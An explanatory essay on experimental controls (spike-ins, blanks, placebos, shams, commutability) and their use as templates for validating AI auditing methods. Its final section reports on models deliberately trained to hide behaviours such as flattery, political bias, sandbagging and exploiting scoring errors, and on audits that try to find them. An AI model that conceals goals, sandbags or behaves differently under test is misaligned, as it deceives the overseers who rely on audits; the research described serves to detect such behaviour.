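# Spike-in, mock and placebo controls as templates for validating AI safety methods

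## What control samples and control groups are for

Experimental controls let a researcher tell whether a result came from the thing under study or from something else. Some are samples for which the researcher already knows the correct result, such as a tube of pure water in a test for a virus. Others are groups of people in a drug trial who receive everything the other patients do except the drug. AI safety researchers, who try to find and remove dangerous behaviour in AI systems, have begun to build equivalent controls for their own methods.

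A home test for COVID-19 has a control built into the strip. The user swirls a nasal swab in a tube of liquid and puts four drops on the strip. A coloured line appears in the test region if the liquid contains a certain protein of the virus, and a separate control line should appear whether or not it does. ACON Laboratories (2023), in its *COVID-19 Antigen Home Test Package Insert for Healthcare Providers*, instructs users to treat any strip without a control line as invalid and to start again with a new swab and a new device. Without a control line, the user can't tell whether an empty test region means that there was no virus or that too little liquid went in to carry any virus to the test line.

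The control line, though, shows only that enough liquid has gone in and flowed along the strip. Someone who barely touched the nostril with the swab would still get a control line, and probably a negative result. ACON recorded no invalid results among 172 tests, but the test still missed infections.

### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a sample or condition in which the researcher knows the effect is present. If the method fails to find it there, a null result on a test sample may only mean that the method is broken. A negative control is a sample or condition in which the researcher knows the effect is absent. If the method still reports a signal, it may give the same signal on a test sample whether or not the effect is present.

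*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a laboratory screen that uses both kinds of control to find compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer around a colony. Each plate has many small wells. Some get a candidate compound, some get an antibiotic that prevents biofilm completely, and some get no compound. If biofilm grows in the antibiotic wells, a candidate's failure on that plate is weak evidence that it doesn't work. If none grows in the untreated wells, every candidate on the plate will look like a success.

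A positive control can also set an upper limit on how large an effect is plausible. Hunter and colleagues take an example from a 2021 paper by Hilgard about experiments in which people play a violent video game and then complete word stems such as KI__, which could become KISS or KILL. Hilgard proposed asking another group, who had not played a game, to write as many aggressive words as they could. If the game appears to have a bigger effect than the direct request, something is probably wrong with the experiment.

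Hunter and colleagues found researchers using "negative control" loosely, for a group that gets no treatment, a group that gets the usual treatment, and a separate population that should not respond at all. The paper also distinguishes a control with a known answer from a control group, which supplies the comparison. This distinction matters for placebos because patients often improve on a placebo without the drug, so a trial measures the drug's effect as the difference between the groups.

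The choice of comparison determines what an experiment measures. Suppose researchers want to know how coffee affects blood pressure. If the comparison group drinks nothing, the difference between the groups reflects everything in the cup, including the water, which can raise some people's blood pressure by itself. Giving the comparison group plain water removes the effect of the fluid, but only giving them decaffeinated coffee isolates the effect of the caffeine.

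### Spike-ins, blanks, vehicles, placebos and shams

A spike-in is a known amount of recognisable foreign material that the researcher adds to a real sample before processing it. It helps show whether a low reading comes from material lost during processing. A laboratory that measures small RNA molecules in human blood, for instance, may add a fixed amount of a non-human RNA. If little of the added RNA is recovered, a low reading for the patient's own RNA may not mean that the blood contained little of it. Pustovalova, Nikolaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Normalization Strategies for miRNA RT-qPCR in Blood-Derived Samples in Obesity Research*, stress that a spike-in checks only the steps after the point of addition. It cannot reveal that the blood had already clotted or been stored badly.

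ACON used the same idea to measure the smallest amount of virus its home test could detect. Its staff mixed heat-inactivated virus into pooled nasal material from healthy donors, put small amounts on swabs and ran the test according to the instructions. At the concentration ACON reports as the limit of detection, all 60 swabs tested positive. Such a result applies to patients only if the added virus behaves in the test like the virus in their noses, a property laboratories call commutability.

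A blank is a sample that contains none of the material of interest. A mock sample goes through the same processing as a real one, but the researcher knows its contents or leaves out the key step. DNA extraction kits carry bacterial DNA of their own, and *Considerations and best practices in animal science 16S ribosomal RNA gene sequencing microbiome studies* warns that in samples with few bacteria this DNA can outnumber the sample's own. Running a blank through the same kit reveals this contamination. A mock sample with a known mixture of bacteria serves as a positive control, which tests whether the process detects bacteria that are present.

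At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent out a test kit that gave false signals in blanks, which are samples containing no virus. The kit used PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect, and had a separate component for each of three stretches of one viral gene. State laboratories got false signals from two of the three components. The CDC's own investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) real-time RT-PCR diagnostic panel*, traced one to synthetic viral sequence that had contaminated the bulk material while it was in a research laboratory for a quality check. The other came from a design flaw, in which two of the kit's ingredients stuck to each other and the reaction copied them. A blank could reveal that both components were faulty, but finding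 the causes took an investigation.

Many drugs need a carrier, such as a solvent or an oil. A vehicle control is the carrier without the drug, and it tests whether the carrier, or the act of giving it, produced the effect. *How important are concurrent vehicle control groups...* (Mecklenburg, Lenz and Hempel, 2023) reviewed 20 long toxicity studies in monkeys. In one study, seven of the twelve animals on the highest dose vomited, as did three of the twelve that received only the vehicle, and the study attributed the vomiting to the vehicle. The difference between the groups leaves some doubt, although in groups this small it could easily be chance. In another study, red blood cell counts fell in the vehicle group too, which suggested that repeated blood sampling was the cause.

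Mecklenburg and colleagues nevertheless argue that such long studies can often do without a vehicle group. Researchers usually know the vehicle well by that stage, and every harmful drug effect in the 20 studies would have been visible from the animals' own earlier measurements or from records of past control animals. The vomiting is an exception, because no reference records for it existed and nobody could have interpreted it without the vehicle group.

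A placebo is a treatment that looks like the real one but lacks the ingredient under test. When patients are randomly assigned and neither they nor their doctors know who got what, a placebo group accounts for everything that could change the course of the illness, or appear to, apart from the drug's own action. This includes the placebo effect, which is the improvement that comes from believing one is taking a drug. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), accounting for that effect is neither the only benefit of a placebo group nor the main one. The group also accounts for spontaneous recovery and regression to the mean, which matters because people tend to join trials when their symptoms are at their worst, and many would have improved anyway.

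A placebo control depends on patients not being able to tell which treatment they received. If the drug causes a dry mouth or a racing heart and the placebo does nothing, many will guess. An active placebo produces noticeable side effects, so that patients cannot use them to identify their treatment.

When the treatment is a procedure, the equivalent of a placebo is a sham, which is the full procedure without the one step thought to matter. Hunter and colleagues describe a study of electrical brain stimulation in which the researchers put electrodes on some participants' heads but never switched on the current. A sham tests whether the rest of the procedure could have produced the benefit. To design one, the researcher has to decide which step they think produces the benefit, which can be hard in surgery.

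The brain stimulation study also had a group that received no intervention. The researchers expected no change in these people, yet some became significantly more or less accurate on the task. Practice is one possible reason. Whatever the cause, these changes made it harder to attribute a change in accuracy after real stimulation to the current.

### Reading a result against its controls

A positive and a negative control can each pass or fail, and the same result in the real sample means something different in each of the four cases.

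| Positive control | Negative control | The method finds something in the real sample | The method finds nothing in the real sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Clean | Probably a real effect | Probably no effect as strong as the one in the positive control |
| Found | Not clean | Possibly background; only a signal well above the negative control counts | Some evidence of absence, if the positive control stood out clearly from the negative |
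| Missed | Clean | Possibly real, since the method has raised no false alarm; worth repeating | Uninformative |
| Missed | Not clean | Uninformative | Uninformative |

Assuming the faulty CDC components could also detect real virus, they belong in the second row. According to *Nucleic Acid and Immunological Diagnostics for SARS-CoV-2*, any signal from the water control in PCR makes the whole set of results suspect.

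The third row causes more trouble in practice because the negative control and the real sample are both clean, which makes it easy to report that nothing is there. Only a positive control distinguishes this case from the first row. Clinical trials face the same problem, and the FDA uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

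Even the conclusion in the first row is only probable. Hunter and colleagues point out that a passed control does not prove there is no flaw, although a failed one is evidence of a flaw. A control can also fail because the researcher was wrong about what it should have shown.

With many controls instead of one, a researcher can estimate error rates. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative samples that the method calls positive. The false negative rate is the share of truly positive samples that it calls negative. ACON tried its home test on 108 people with symptoms and treated PCR results as correct. The home test missed 2 of the 30 people with the virus, a false negative rate of about 7%. It had no false positives among the 78 people without the virus, but with a sample that small, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 5%.

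These rates depend heavily on which positives the researcher chose. The same insert reports a larger study that followed people from before they were infected and pooled results across three brands of home test. Among 97 people who had no symptoms on the first day of their infection, a single test that day detected 9, a false negative rate of 91%. Infections are harder to detect in people who are in the first days and have no symptoms than in people who already feel ill, and a method validated only on easy positives will look better than it is.

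### Language models and the methods that need checking

A language model is a neural network, a program that turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and predicts the next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's internal settings, often billions of them, until its predictions over a huge body of text improve. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of helpful answers. They don't write the resulting behaviour by hand, so they can't look it up in the code.

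Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. Researchers can both read and change them. A steering vector is a direction, in practice a fixed list of numbers, that a researcher adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour. One common method is to average the activations over texts in which the model refuses a request, subtract the average over texts in which it complies, and add the difference to the model's activations to make refusals more likely. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for reading activations. It breaks them into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name.

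AI safety researchers have borrowed the term "model organism" from biology for a model that they deliberately train to have a known flaw. It serves as a positive control, since a method for finding flaws ought to find this one. Unlike a tube of water used as a control, a model can recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is somewhat like a patient who has worked out which pill is the placebo.

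The methods that need validation fall under interpretability, auditing and safety training. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internals. A tool that seems to detect whether a model believes it is under observation may be picking up a single word that appears only in the prompts for the observed condition. Auditors search a finished model for hidden flaws or goals. An audit that finds nothing looks the same whether the model is sound or the auditors had no way to find the flaw. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make harmful behaviour rarer. The behaviour may become rarer because almost any further training would have disrupted it, or because the model has learned to behave well only when it recognises a test.

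## Synthetic RNA added to sequencing samples

Researchers who measure gene activity have used spike-ins for well over a decade, and for much of that time they have disagreed about how far to trust them. They usually use RNA sequencing. When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene's DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA), so the number of mRNA molecules roughly indicates how active the gene is. A laboratory extracts RNA from the cells, converts it into DNA fragments and copies those many times to make a collection called a library. A machine then reads millions of the fragments, and software matches each read to a gene and counts the reads per gene. Every step loses or distorts some of the material. The machine also reads roughly the same number of fragments however much RNA the cells contained, so a gene's read count reflects its share of the total RNA and not its amount.

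### The ERCC controls

In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted a meeting about the lack of a common reference material for such measurements. The meeting led to the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC). *Evaluation of the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC) reference material* (Pine, Munro and colleagues, 2016) reports that the consortium assembled 176 DNA sequences from which a laboratory can make RNA, and that NIST now distributes 96 of them.

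Some of the control sequences are invented, and others come from a common bacterium or a deep-sea vent microbe. They have to be foreign to the sample, because software must never mistake a control for one of the sample's own genes. Jiang, Schlesinger and colleagues (2011), in *Synthetic spike-in standards for RNA-seq experiments*, sequenced a library of only the controls, and fewer than one read in 10,000 matched the human genome.

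The controls differ in length and chemical composition, as natural mRNAs do, and both properties affect how well a molecule survives the procedure. The most abundant control in a mix is about a million times (2 to the power of 20) as common as the rarest. This range roughly matches the spread among a cell's genes and lets a researcher see at what concentration the method starts to miss RNAs.

Different mixes contain the same controls in known ratios. The consortium's tests used five groups of controls, combined into four mixes. One group made up 10% of every mix, while the shares of the other four varied between mixes, each taking the values 10%, 15%, 25% and 40%. If a laboratory adds different mixes to two samples, a group that makes up 10% of one mix and 40% of the other should show a fourfold difference, so it is a positive control with a known effect size. The group that stays at 10%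 should show no difference, so it is a negative control.

### What the controls revealed about sequencing

Jiang and colleagues added 96 synthetic RNA controls to human and fruit fly RNA. The controls' read counts rose almost in proportion to their concentration over six orders of magnitude, with a correlation above 0.96 on a logarithmic scale. Only about 2% of the reads were needed to draw a calibration curve.

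Researchers can use such a curve to convert read counts into numbers of molecules. Jiang and colleagues combined it with the known RNA yield of a fly cell to estimate that 44% of the transcripts (RNA copies of genes) they detected were present at less than one copy per cell on average. They did not determine how many of those transcripts matter to the cell.

In the library made only of controls, the method failed to detect six of them. Five were among the rarest, with so few molecules present that each had a 30% to 90% probability of being detected. The sixth was common enough that the method should almost certainly have detected it. It is one of the shortest controls and probably folds up on itself, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that it was lost when the laboratory sorted molecules by size. A short natural transcript could be lost in the same way, making its gene look inactive.

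The controls also provided a false positive rate for detecting "antisense" RNA, which cells sometimes make from the DNA strand opposite a gene. The sequencing procedure occasionally assigns a read to the wrong strand. The controls' orientation was known, so any antisense read from them had to be an error. The average error rate was 0.7%, and one control reached 3%. So if 0.5% of a gene's reads are antisense, that is no evidence that the cell makes antisense RNA from it.

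A less welcome finding concerned the noise. If reading fragments were like drawing balls from a well-mixed urn, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A control that averages 10,000 reads would then typically vary by about 100 reads, or 1%. Across 44 human libraries the controls varied significantly more than that. The counts fitted a negative binomial distribution, in which

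variance = μ + φμ²

where μ is the mean count and φ measures the extra variation. With φ at 0.01, a value chosen only for illustration, the same control would vary by about 1,000 reads, or 10%. More sequencing shrinks the first term relative to the mean but does nothing about the second. Jiang and colleagues did not see the extra variation when they ran one library several times on the sequencing machine, so it must arise while the library is being made. The controls have no biology of their own, which means that two identical samples would show the same scatter in their genes.

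Some errors were systematic. Counts for a control agreed better between two libraries than with its known concentration, because the molecule's length and composition biased the counts in the same way each time. Comparing one gene across two samples is therefore more reliable than comparing two genes within one sample.

These conclusions depend on the controls having been mixed correctly. Jiang and colleagues found two controls whose counts made no sense and suspected mistakes in the complicated mixing scheme. Pine and colleagues, who tested the same series of mixes, list one of the two as missing from the mixes. They also found that another control gave its strongest signal in the mix that should have contained the least of it, on all six measuring platforms. Four of these were microarrays, an older technology that works by different chemistry. Because the fault appeared on every platform,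 it probably lay in the sample, and the pattern fitted a different group of controls, so someone had probably put this control in the wrong group. Seven more controls were copies of the wrong strand.

### Correcting a sample with its spike-ins

Besides using spike-ins to measure how well the method works, many researchers use them to correct the data, a step called normalisation. Suppose a drug doubles the output of every gene in a cell. A laboratory adds the same amount of spike-in to treated and untreated cells, and reads a million fragments from each.

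| | Untreated | Treated, as counted | Treated, after spike-in scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 98,000 | 99,000 | 196,000 |
| All other genes | 882,000 | 890,900 | 1,764,000 |
| Spike-in | 20,000 | 10,100 | 20,000 |

The common way to compare samples is to scale them to the same total number of reads. Here the totals already match, and gene A appears to have risen by 1%. The doubling shows only in the spike-in, whose share has almost halved because twice as much cellular RNA now surrounds it. Spike-in scaling uses this:

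size factor = spike-in reads in the sample ÷ spike-in reads in the reference sample

corrected count = raw count ÷ size factor

The treated sample's size factor is 10,100 ÷ 20,000, or 0.505. Dividing 99,000 by 0.505 gives about 196,000. Gene A's RNA has doubled, as has every other gene's.

Instead of using spike-ins, other methods assume that most genes did not change and use those genes as the reference. That works for a drug that affects a few dozen genes, but not in this example, where every gene changed.

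Scaling recovers the doubling only if the amount of spike-in is proportional to the number of cells. Laboratories often take an equal weight of RNA from each sample. If they add the spike-in after that, each sample contains the same ratio of spike-in to cellular RNA, and scaling will again show no change.

Lovén and colleagues made this point in 2012 with c-Myc, a protein that many cancers overproduce. Cells with a lot of c-Myc make more RNA from most of their already active genes. Standard scaling forced the totals to match, so genes that had risen less than average appeared to have fallen. Correcting the data with ERCC controls, added in proportion to the number of cells, showed that most of the active genes had gone up. This raised the concern that many published lists of "switched off" genes might have resulted from the same error.

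### The dispute over spike-in correction

In *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples*, Risso, Ngai and colleagues (2014) pointed out that the data behind the c-Myc demonstration had no replicates, so nobody could tell how much the spike-ins varied by themselves. They argued that a correction can be trusted only if the biological difference under study does not affect the spike-in counts and technical disturbances affect spike-ins and genes alike.

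They checked both in two datasets. One came from a large benchmarking project that had sequenced two commercial RNA samples, a mixed human reference and human brain, 128 times in all. The other compared three treated and three untreated samples of zebrafish cells. In both datasets, the share of reads from the spike-ins varied widely and was often far from what the laboratory had intended. The share was consistently higher in brain than in the mixed reference, and higher in the treated zebrafish samples than in the untreated ones.

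I would not read too much into that last pattern, because a spike-in's share should rise when a sample contains less mRNA.

Brain RNA contains a smaller proportion of mRNA than the mixed reference, which explains at least part of the first difference, and the treatment may have had a similar effect in the fish. The difference between two untreated fish samples is harder to explain. The spike-ins and most genes followed different trends in that comparison, and correcting by the spike-ins made nearly every gene appear more active in one sample than in the other. Risso and colleagues concluded that the ERCC controls were not reliable enough for ordinary scaling.

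Their own method, RUV ("remove unwanted variation"), still uses controls. It looks for patterns of disturbance among them, then estimates how strongly each pattern affects each gene. The controls have to undergo the same disturbances as the genes, but they no longer need to be affected to the same degree. RUV gave sensible results with the spike-ins, and better ones with a larger set of the sample's own genes that seemed unaffected by the treatment. Only 59 spike-ins were usable, which left little data for estimating the patterns.

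Tung, Blischak and colleagues (2017), in *Batch effects and the effective design of single-cell gene expression studies*, found a similar problem in single cells. They took stem cell lines from three people, processed each line in three separate batches and added ERCC controls to every cell. They discarded one batch because almost every cell in it had far too many spike-in reads, apparently because of a pipetting error. In the remaining 564 cells, the spike-in counts differed between batches, as expected, but also between donors. The donor accounted for a median of 9% of the variation in a control's count and the batch for 5%. The donor should have made no difference, because the added RNA was the same for everyone.

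These percentages are rough because they come from three donors and eight batches, and the evidence that the total spike-in count differed by donor was weak (p = 0.08). Still, Tung and colleagues had good reason to conclude that the controls could not remove differences between batches. They continued to use the controls to adjust for some of the technical differences between individual cells.

Lun, Calero-Nieto and colleagues (2017) replied in *Assessing the reliability of spike-in normalization for analyses of single-cell RNA* by measuring how much error the spike-ins themselves introduce. They put single mouse cells into the wells of a plate and added two sets of synthetic RNA to each well, the ERCC controls and a second commercial set. They added the sets separately in two thirds of the wells. In the rest, they added the two sets already mixed, so their ratio could not vary between wells.

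For each well they took the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets' read counts. Anything that affects both sets equally, such as a poor reaction in that well, cancels out. What remains in the premixed wells is noise from the rest of the procedure, and the separate wells have the same noise plus two independent pipetting errors. Hence

pipetting variance = (variance in separate wells − variance in premixed wells) ÷ 2

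The difference was too small to detect. The remaining noise could throw off a size factor by at most about 8%, while the cells typically needed corrections of 30% or more. When Lun and colleagues simulated errors of this size in real datasets, the list of genes that differed between groups of cells changed by less than 5%.

This is good evidence that careful pipetting isn't the weak point, at least within a plate. It is weaker evidence for the other condition, that synthetic RNA behaves like a cell's own. Both sets were synthetic, so a disturbance that affects synthetic RNA differently from a cell's own would largely cancel out of the ratio between them. Lun and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between synthetic and natural RNA is probably larger than the one they measured. They also excluded batch correction, which was Tung and colleagues' main concern, and counting absolute numbers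 of molecules.

They suggest that Risso and colleagues' results reflect a problem with bulk samples, where the experimenter must estimate the number of cells or amount of RNA before deciding how much spike-in to add. Single cells each get the same amount. This explanation seems plausible, though neither group tested it. On the evidence so far, spike-in scaling is reasonable for comparing cells within a plate, but much less so for comparing batches or bulk samples.

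### Spike-ins for chromatin

The same problem arises in ChIP-seq, which maps where particular proteins or chemical marks occur along DNA. In a cell, DNA winds around proteins called histones to form chromatin. The laboratory cuts the chromatin into fragments, uses an antibody to pull out those with a certain mark, and sequences their DNA.

Egan, Yuan and colleagues (2016), in *An Alternative Approach to ChIP-Seq Normalization Enables Detection of Genome-Wide Changes*, studied drugs that block EZH2, an enzyme that places a mark called H3K27me3 on histones. Standard ChIP-seq showed no decrease in the mark, although two other techniques confirmed that the drugs had removed much of it from lymphoma and lung cancer cells. The antibody had pulled out less DNA from the treated cells, but laboratories copy the DNA and then sequence about the same amount from each sample, which erases the difference.

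Egan and colleagues drew up five criteria for a spike-in that would solve this:

1. Every sample contains the same amount of it.
2. It goes in early enough to pass through the whole procedure.
3. There is little enough of it that it doesn't interfere with the library or use up most of the reads.
4. Its sequences are unmistakable in the final data.
5. It works with any sample and any antibody.

Fruit fly chromatin easily meets the fourth criterion. The fifth was harder to meet because earlier methods needed the experimenter's antibody to also recognise the mark on the added chromatin. Egan and colleagues removed this requirement by adding a second antibody that binds only to a histone found in flies.

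The treated samples then produced more fly reads than the untreated ones, which had received only the drug's solvent. The correction factor was the number of fly reads in the untreated sample divided by the number in the treated sample. After this correction, the mark had fallen about fourfold in the lymphoma cells and fivefold in the lung cancer cells. The researchers also ran the procedure on two marks that the drugs do not affect, and the correction changed little. This check was important because a faulty correction could have lowered those marks too. Several of the authors worked for Active Motif, which sells spike-in reagents, but the other two techniques also showed a decrease.

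The third criterion was hard to meet in practice. The aim was about a million fly reads per sample, but the first lymphoma experiment yielded only 102,000. With rarer marks, the same amount of fly chromatin could take up more than 30% of all reads.

*A physical basis for quantitative ChIP-sequencing* (Dickson, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2020) raises a more basic objection. Fragments compete for a limited amount of antibody, so when a drug removes most of the mark from the cells, more antibody is left to capture the spike-in. In the paper's own experiment with an EZH2 inhibitor, the antibody captured 8% of the marked synthetic spike-ins in untreated samples and 88% in treated ones. Capture can rise little above 88%, so it would hardly change if the mark fell further.

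Dickson and colleagues propose doing without spike-ins. Their method, siQ-ChIP, tracks how much material enters and leaves each step and uses this to calculate the fraction of chromatin the antibody captured. It gave about a twofold difference between the treated and untreated samples, whereas the spike-ins implied a sixfold difference. They think the sixfold figure is wrong because no measurement of the material supports it.

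The two figures may not measure the same quantity, though. If the antibody catches a larger fraction of a mark that has become scarce, the captured material will fall by less than the mark itself. A spike-in that behaves like the cell's chromatin should correct for that difference. The objection about saturation holds either way, but it applies less to Egan and colleagues' design, where a separate antibody catches the fly chromatin. The main antibody still caught some fly chromatin, and they limited the problem by counting only reads from places where the fly histone is found.

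Many users have neglected simpler checks. In September 2024, Lauren Patel, Yuwei Cao and colleagues published a review of public ChIP-seq datasets in *Nature Biotechnology*. They reanalysed the data, ran their own experiments and made nine recommendations. The senior author, Alon Goren, said in UC San Diego's announcement, *Technique to Study How Proteins Bind to DNA is Easily Misused*, that the results "call the biological conclusions drawn from this approach into question".

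Free reports in *Top tips for spike-in normalization* that researchers often assumed the ratio of spike-in to sample chromatin was the same in both conditions and never checked. If the treated sample accidentally receives 30% more spike-in, every normalized count in it will be too low by a factor of 1.3, and a drug that does nothing will seem to have removed 23% of the mark. The review recommends sequencing some of the mixed chromatin before adding the antibody, to measure the actual ratio. It also recommends three or four replicates and confirmation by an unrelated technique, such as mass spectrometry.

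None of this makes the uncorrected data safer. *Appropriate normalization is critical to improve reproducibility of tissue ChIP-seq* (2025) compared prostate tumours from three mice and found that spike-in scaling did better than two methods based on read totals. The sample is very small, but the alternatives also rely on assumptions, which are often harder to check.

### Commutability

A correction can fail even when every sample receives the right amount of spike-in, because the spike-in may not respond to the procedure as the sample does. Clinical chemists encountered this problem in the 1970s with the control materials that hospital laboratories used for measuring enzymes in blood. Two methods could give matching results on patients' blood but different results on the control. They called a control commutable if the relationship between the methods' results was the same for the control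 as for patients' samples.

To test this, a laboratory measures the control and a few dozen patients' samples with both methods. It plots one method's results against the other's, fits a line to the patients' results and draws a band around the line wide enough to contain about 95% of further patients' results. The control is commutable for those two methods if it falls inside the band. If it doesn't, something about the control affects one method and not the other.

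Suppose that method B reads 10% higher than method A on patients' blood, give or take a few per cent. A control that reads 100 on A passes if it reads 110 on B, but fails if it reads 140. If a laboratory adjusted method B until the failing control read 100, it would divide all of B's results by 1.4. A patient who measured 100 on A would then measure 79 on B, so the gap between the methods would have grown from 10% to 21%.

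Passing is weak evidence when the two methods agree poorly on patients' samples, because the band is then so wide that almost any control will fall inside it. The result also applies only to the methods compared, so a new method requires a new test.

Most of the RNA in a cell is not mRNA, and laboratories that sequence mRNA exclude the other RNA in one of two ways. They either capture mRNA by the long run of the letter A at its end, or remove the unwanted RNA and keep what is left. The ERCC controls have much shorter runs of A than natural mRNA. Risso and colleagues cite work by Qing and colleagues in which the controls' share of reads depended on which method the laboratory used. A full test would measure the same samples both ways and check whether the controls' share of reads shifts as much as that of natural mRNAs of similar length and abundance.

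Tung and colleagues would rather replace the synthetic controls with natural RNA from a distant species, such as fly RNA in a study of human cells. Natural RNA should behave more like the sample and would supply thousands of different molecules instead of a few dozen, but its exact contents are less certain. Lun and colleagues decided against using natural RNA in their own experiment because they expected it to be hard to use the same pool across batches and to judge how much to add. Microbiologists who add whole bacteria to their samples can also test how well the cells break open, which is impossible with purified RNA.

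## Hidden behaviours planted in models to test audits

An alignment audit is a search for hidden flaws or goals in an AI model, usually before a company releases it. The auditors, who may be people or other AI models, chat with the model, read records of its work and sometimes inspect its activations. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws, so nobody can say what share of them an audit would catch. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore audit models in which researchers have planted a concerning behaviour. An audit's hit rate is the share of planted behaviours it finds.

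### Counteraudits and blind games

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, called this "counterauditing". They tested five methods that turn the workings of an image classifier, a network that names the object in a photograph, into pictures a person can inspect. They assembled 24 networks with known faults and 12 normal ones that differed only in the random numbers used in training. For each network they calculated

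anomaly score = average distance from the normal networks' pictures ÷ average distance among the normal networks' pictures

and counted a fault as detected if the network scored higher than all 12 normal ones.

The methods detected nearly all the faults that had noticeably reduced a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs. None of them detected the three networks trained without any images of one class, such as backpacks, or the network trained on photographs with blurred faces. Results for the other faults varied by method. Integrated Gradients detected all four networks trained on images with a telltale number in the corner, but only one of six with a backdoor, a hidden trigger of the kind researchers also plant to test safety training. Caricatures detected all six networks with backdoors, but only one of the four trained on numbered images. A method's hit rate therefore depends on the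 flaws used to measure it. Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made their test easy, so a failure on it is more informative than a pass.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game, in which teams investigated a language model without being told its hidden objective. The model had learned to pursue high scores from its training process by exploiting errors in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

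Blinding matters because someone who knows the answer can recognise it in evidence that would otherwise mean little, and can keep adjusting a method until the answer appears. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a later game with models trained to sandbag, or underperform on tests of ability. After the auditors learned the answers, the researchers tried several more methods. Some looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues warn that this is weak evidence that the auditors could have won with them under blind conditions.

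Three successes from four teams are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and the same teams can't narrow that range because people can play a blind game only once. Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as the researchers like.

### AuditBench

AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a freely available model, and trained copies of it to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular settings. One model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

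Each behaviour was planted in two ways. One set of models was trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other set was trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. These documents described what the models were supposed to do but contained no demonstrations.

Many of the resulting models described their hidden behaviour when asked directly, which would have made the audits too easy. To conceal the behaviour, the researchers used one AI model to elicit confessions and another to rewrite the answers without them. They then trained half of the models on the rewritten answers. They trained the other half on the rewritten answers and against the original confessions, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), and these models confessed less often than the first half. Combining 14 behaviours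 with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Sheshadri and colleagues told it that the target had a planted behaviour. After producing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to submit ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target with each of 13 set-ups, which were ordinary chat alone and chat plus one of twelve tools.

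Three of the tools changed how the agent questioned the target. With prefilling, the agent wrote the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target wrote the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the target continued raw text outside any conversation. The agent could use these tools by hand or through a "scaffold", in which a helper model generated up to 100 varied inputs at once. Another tool provided records from Petri, an automated program that tests a model in many scenarios. Five tools worked on the target's activations: a sparse autoencoder, two steering vectors, the logit lens (which translates activations in the middle of the network into words) and activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in plain language).

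| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with scaffold | 51.6% |
| User sampling with scaffold | 53.2% |
| Text completion with scaffold | 58.0% |
| Petri records | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scaffolds helped, partly because the agent often didn't use tools it had to operate itself. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it for manual use. User sampling with the scaffold exposed the hidden behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model that flatters Anthropic researchers and 14 of 16 on another, because the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

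Tools that read activations helped with some targets. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. Ordinary chat uncovered this in 1 of 16 runs, the sparse autoencoder in 8 and activation oracles in 14. But over the whole benchmark, the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens added little. Steering towards honesty made results worse, partly because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent then investigated them.

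The way researchers trained the target model affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the set-ups, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker concealment and in 22.2% on conversation-trained models with KTO. On the latter, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

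These rates are useful for comparing tools, but I'm wary of reading any of them as the chance that an audit would catch a real flaw. The agent was told there was something to find, and it had ten guesses. An agent that always included flattery among its guesses would score on every flattering model without investigating. Researchers could measure how much of the 35.5% comes from guessing by running the same agent on unmodified Llama and counting how often its guesses match one of the 14 behaviours.

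### Checking that the flaw is there

A planted behaviour is a positive control only if the model actually has it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked this before using AuditBench models to test a new auditing method. They used versions built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and set two conditions in advance. On prompts meant to bring out the behaviour, the model had to show it more than half the time. The model also had to show the behaviour more often than unmodified Qwen3-14B, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points.

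Only 7 of the 13 screened models passed. The failures included the models meant to flatter users, defer to users who are wrong, promote themselves or favour Russia.

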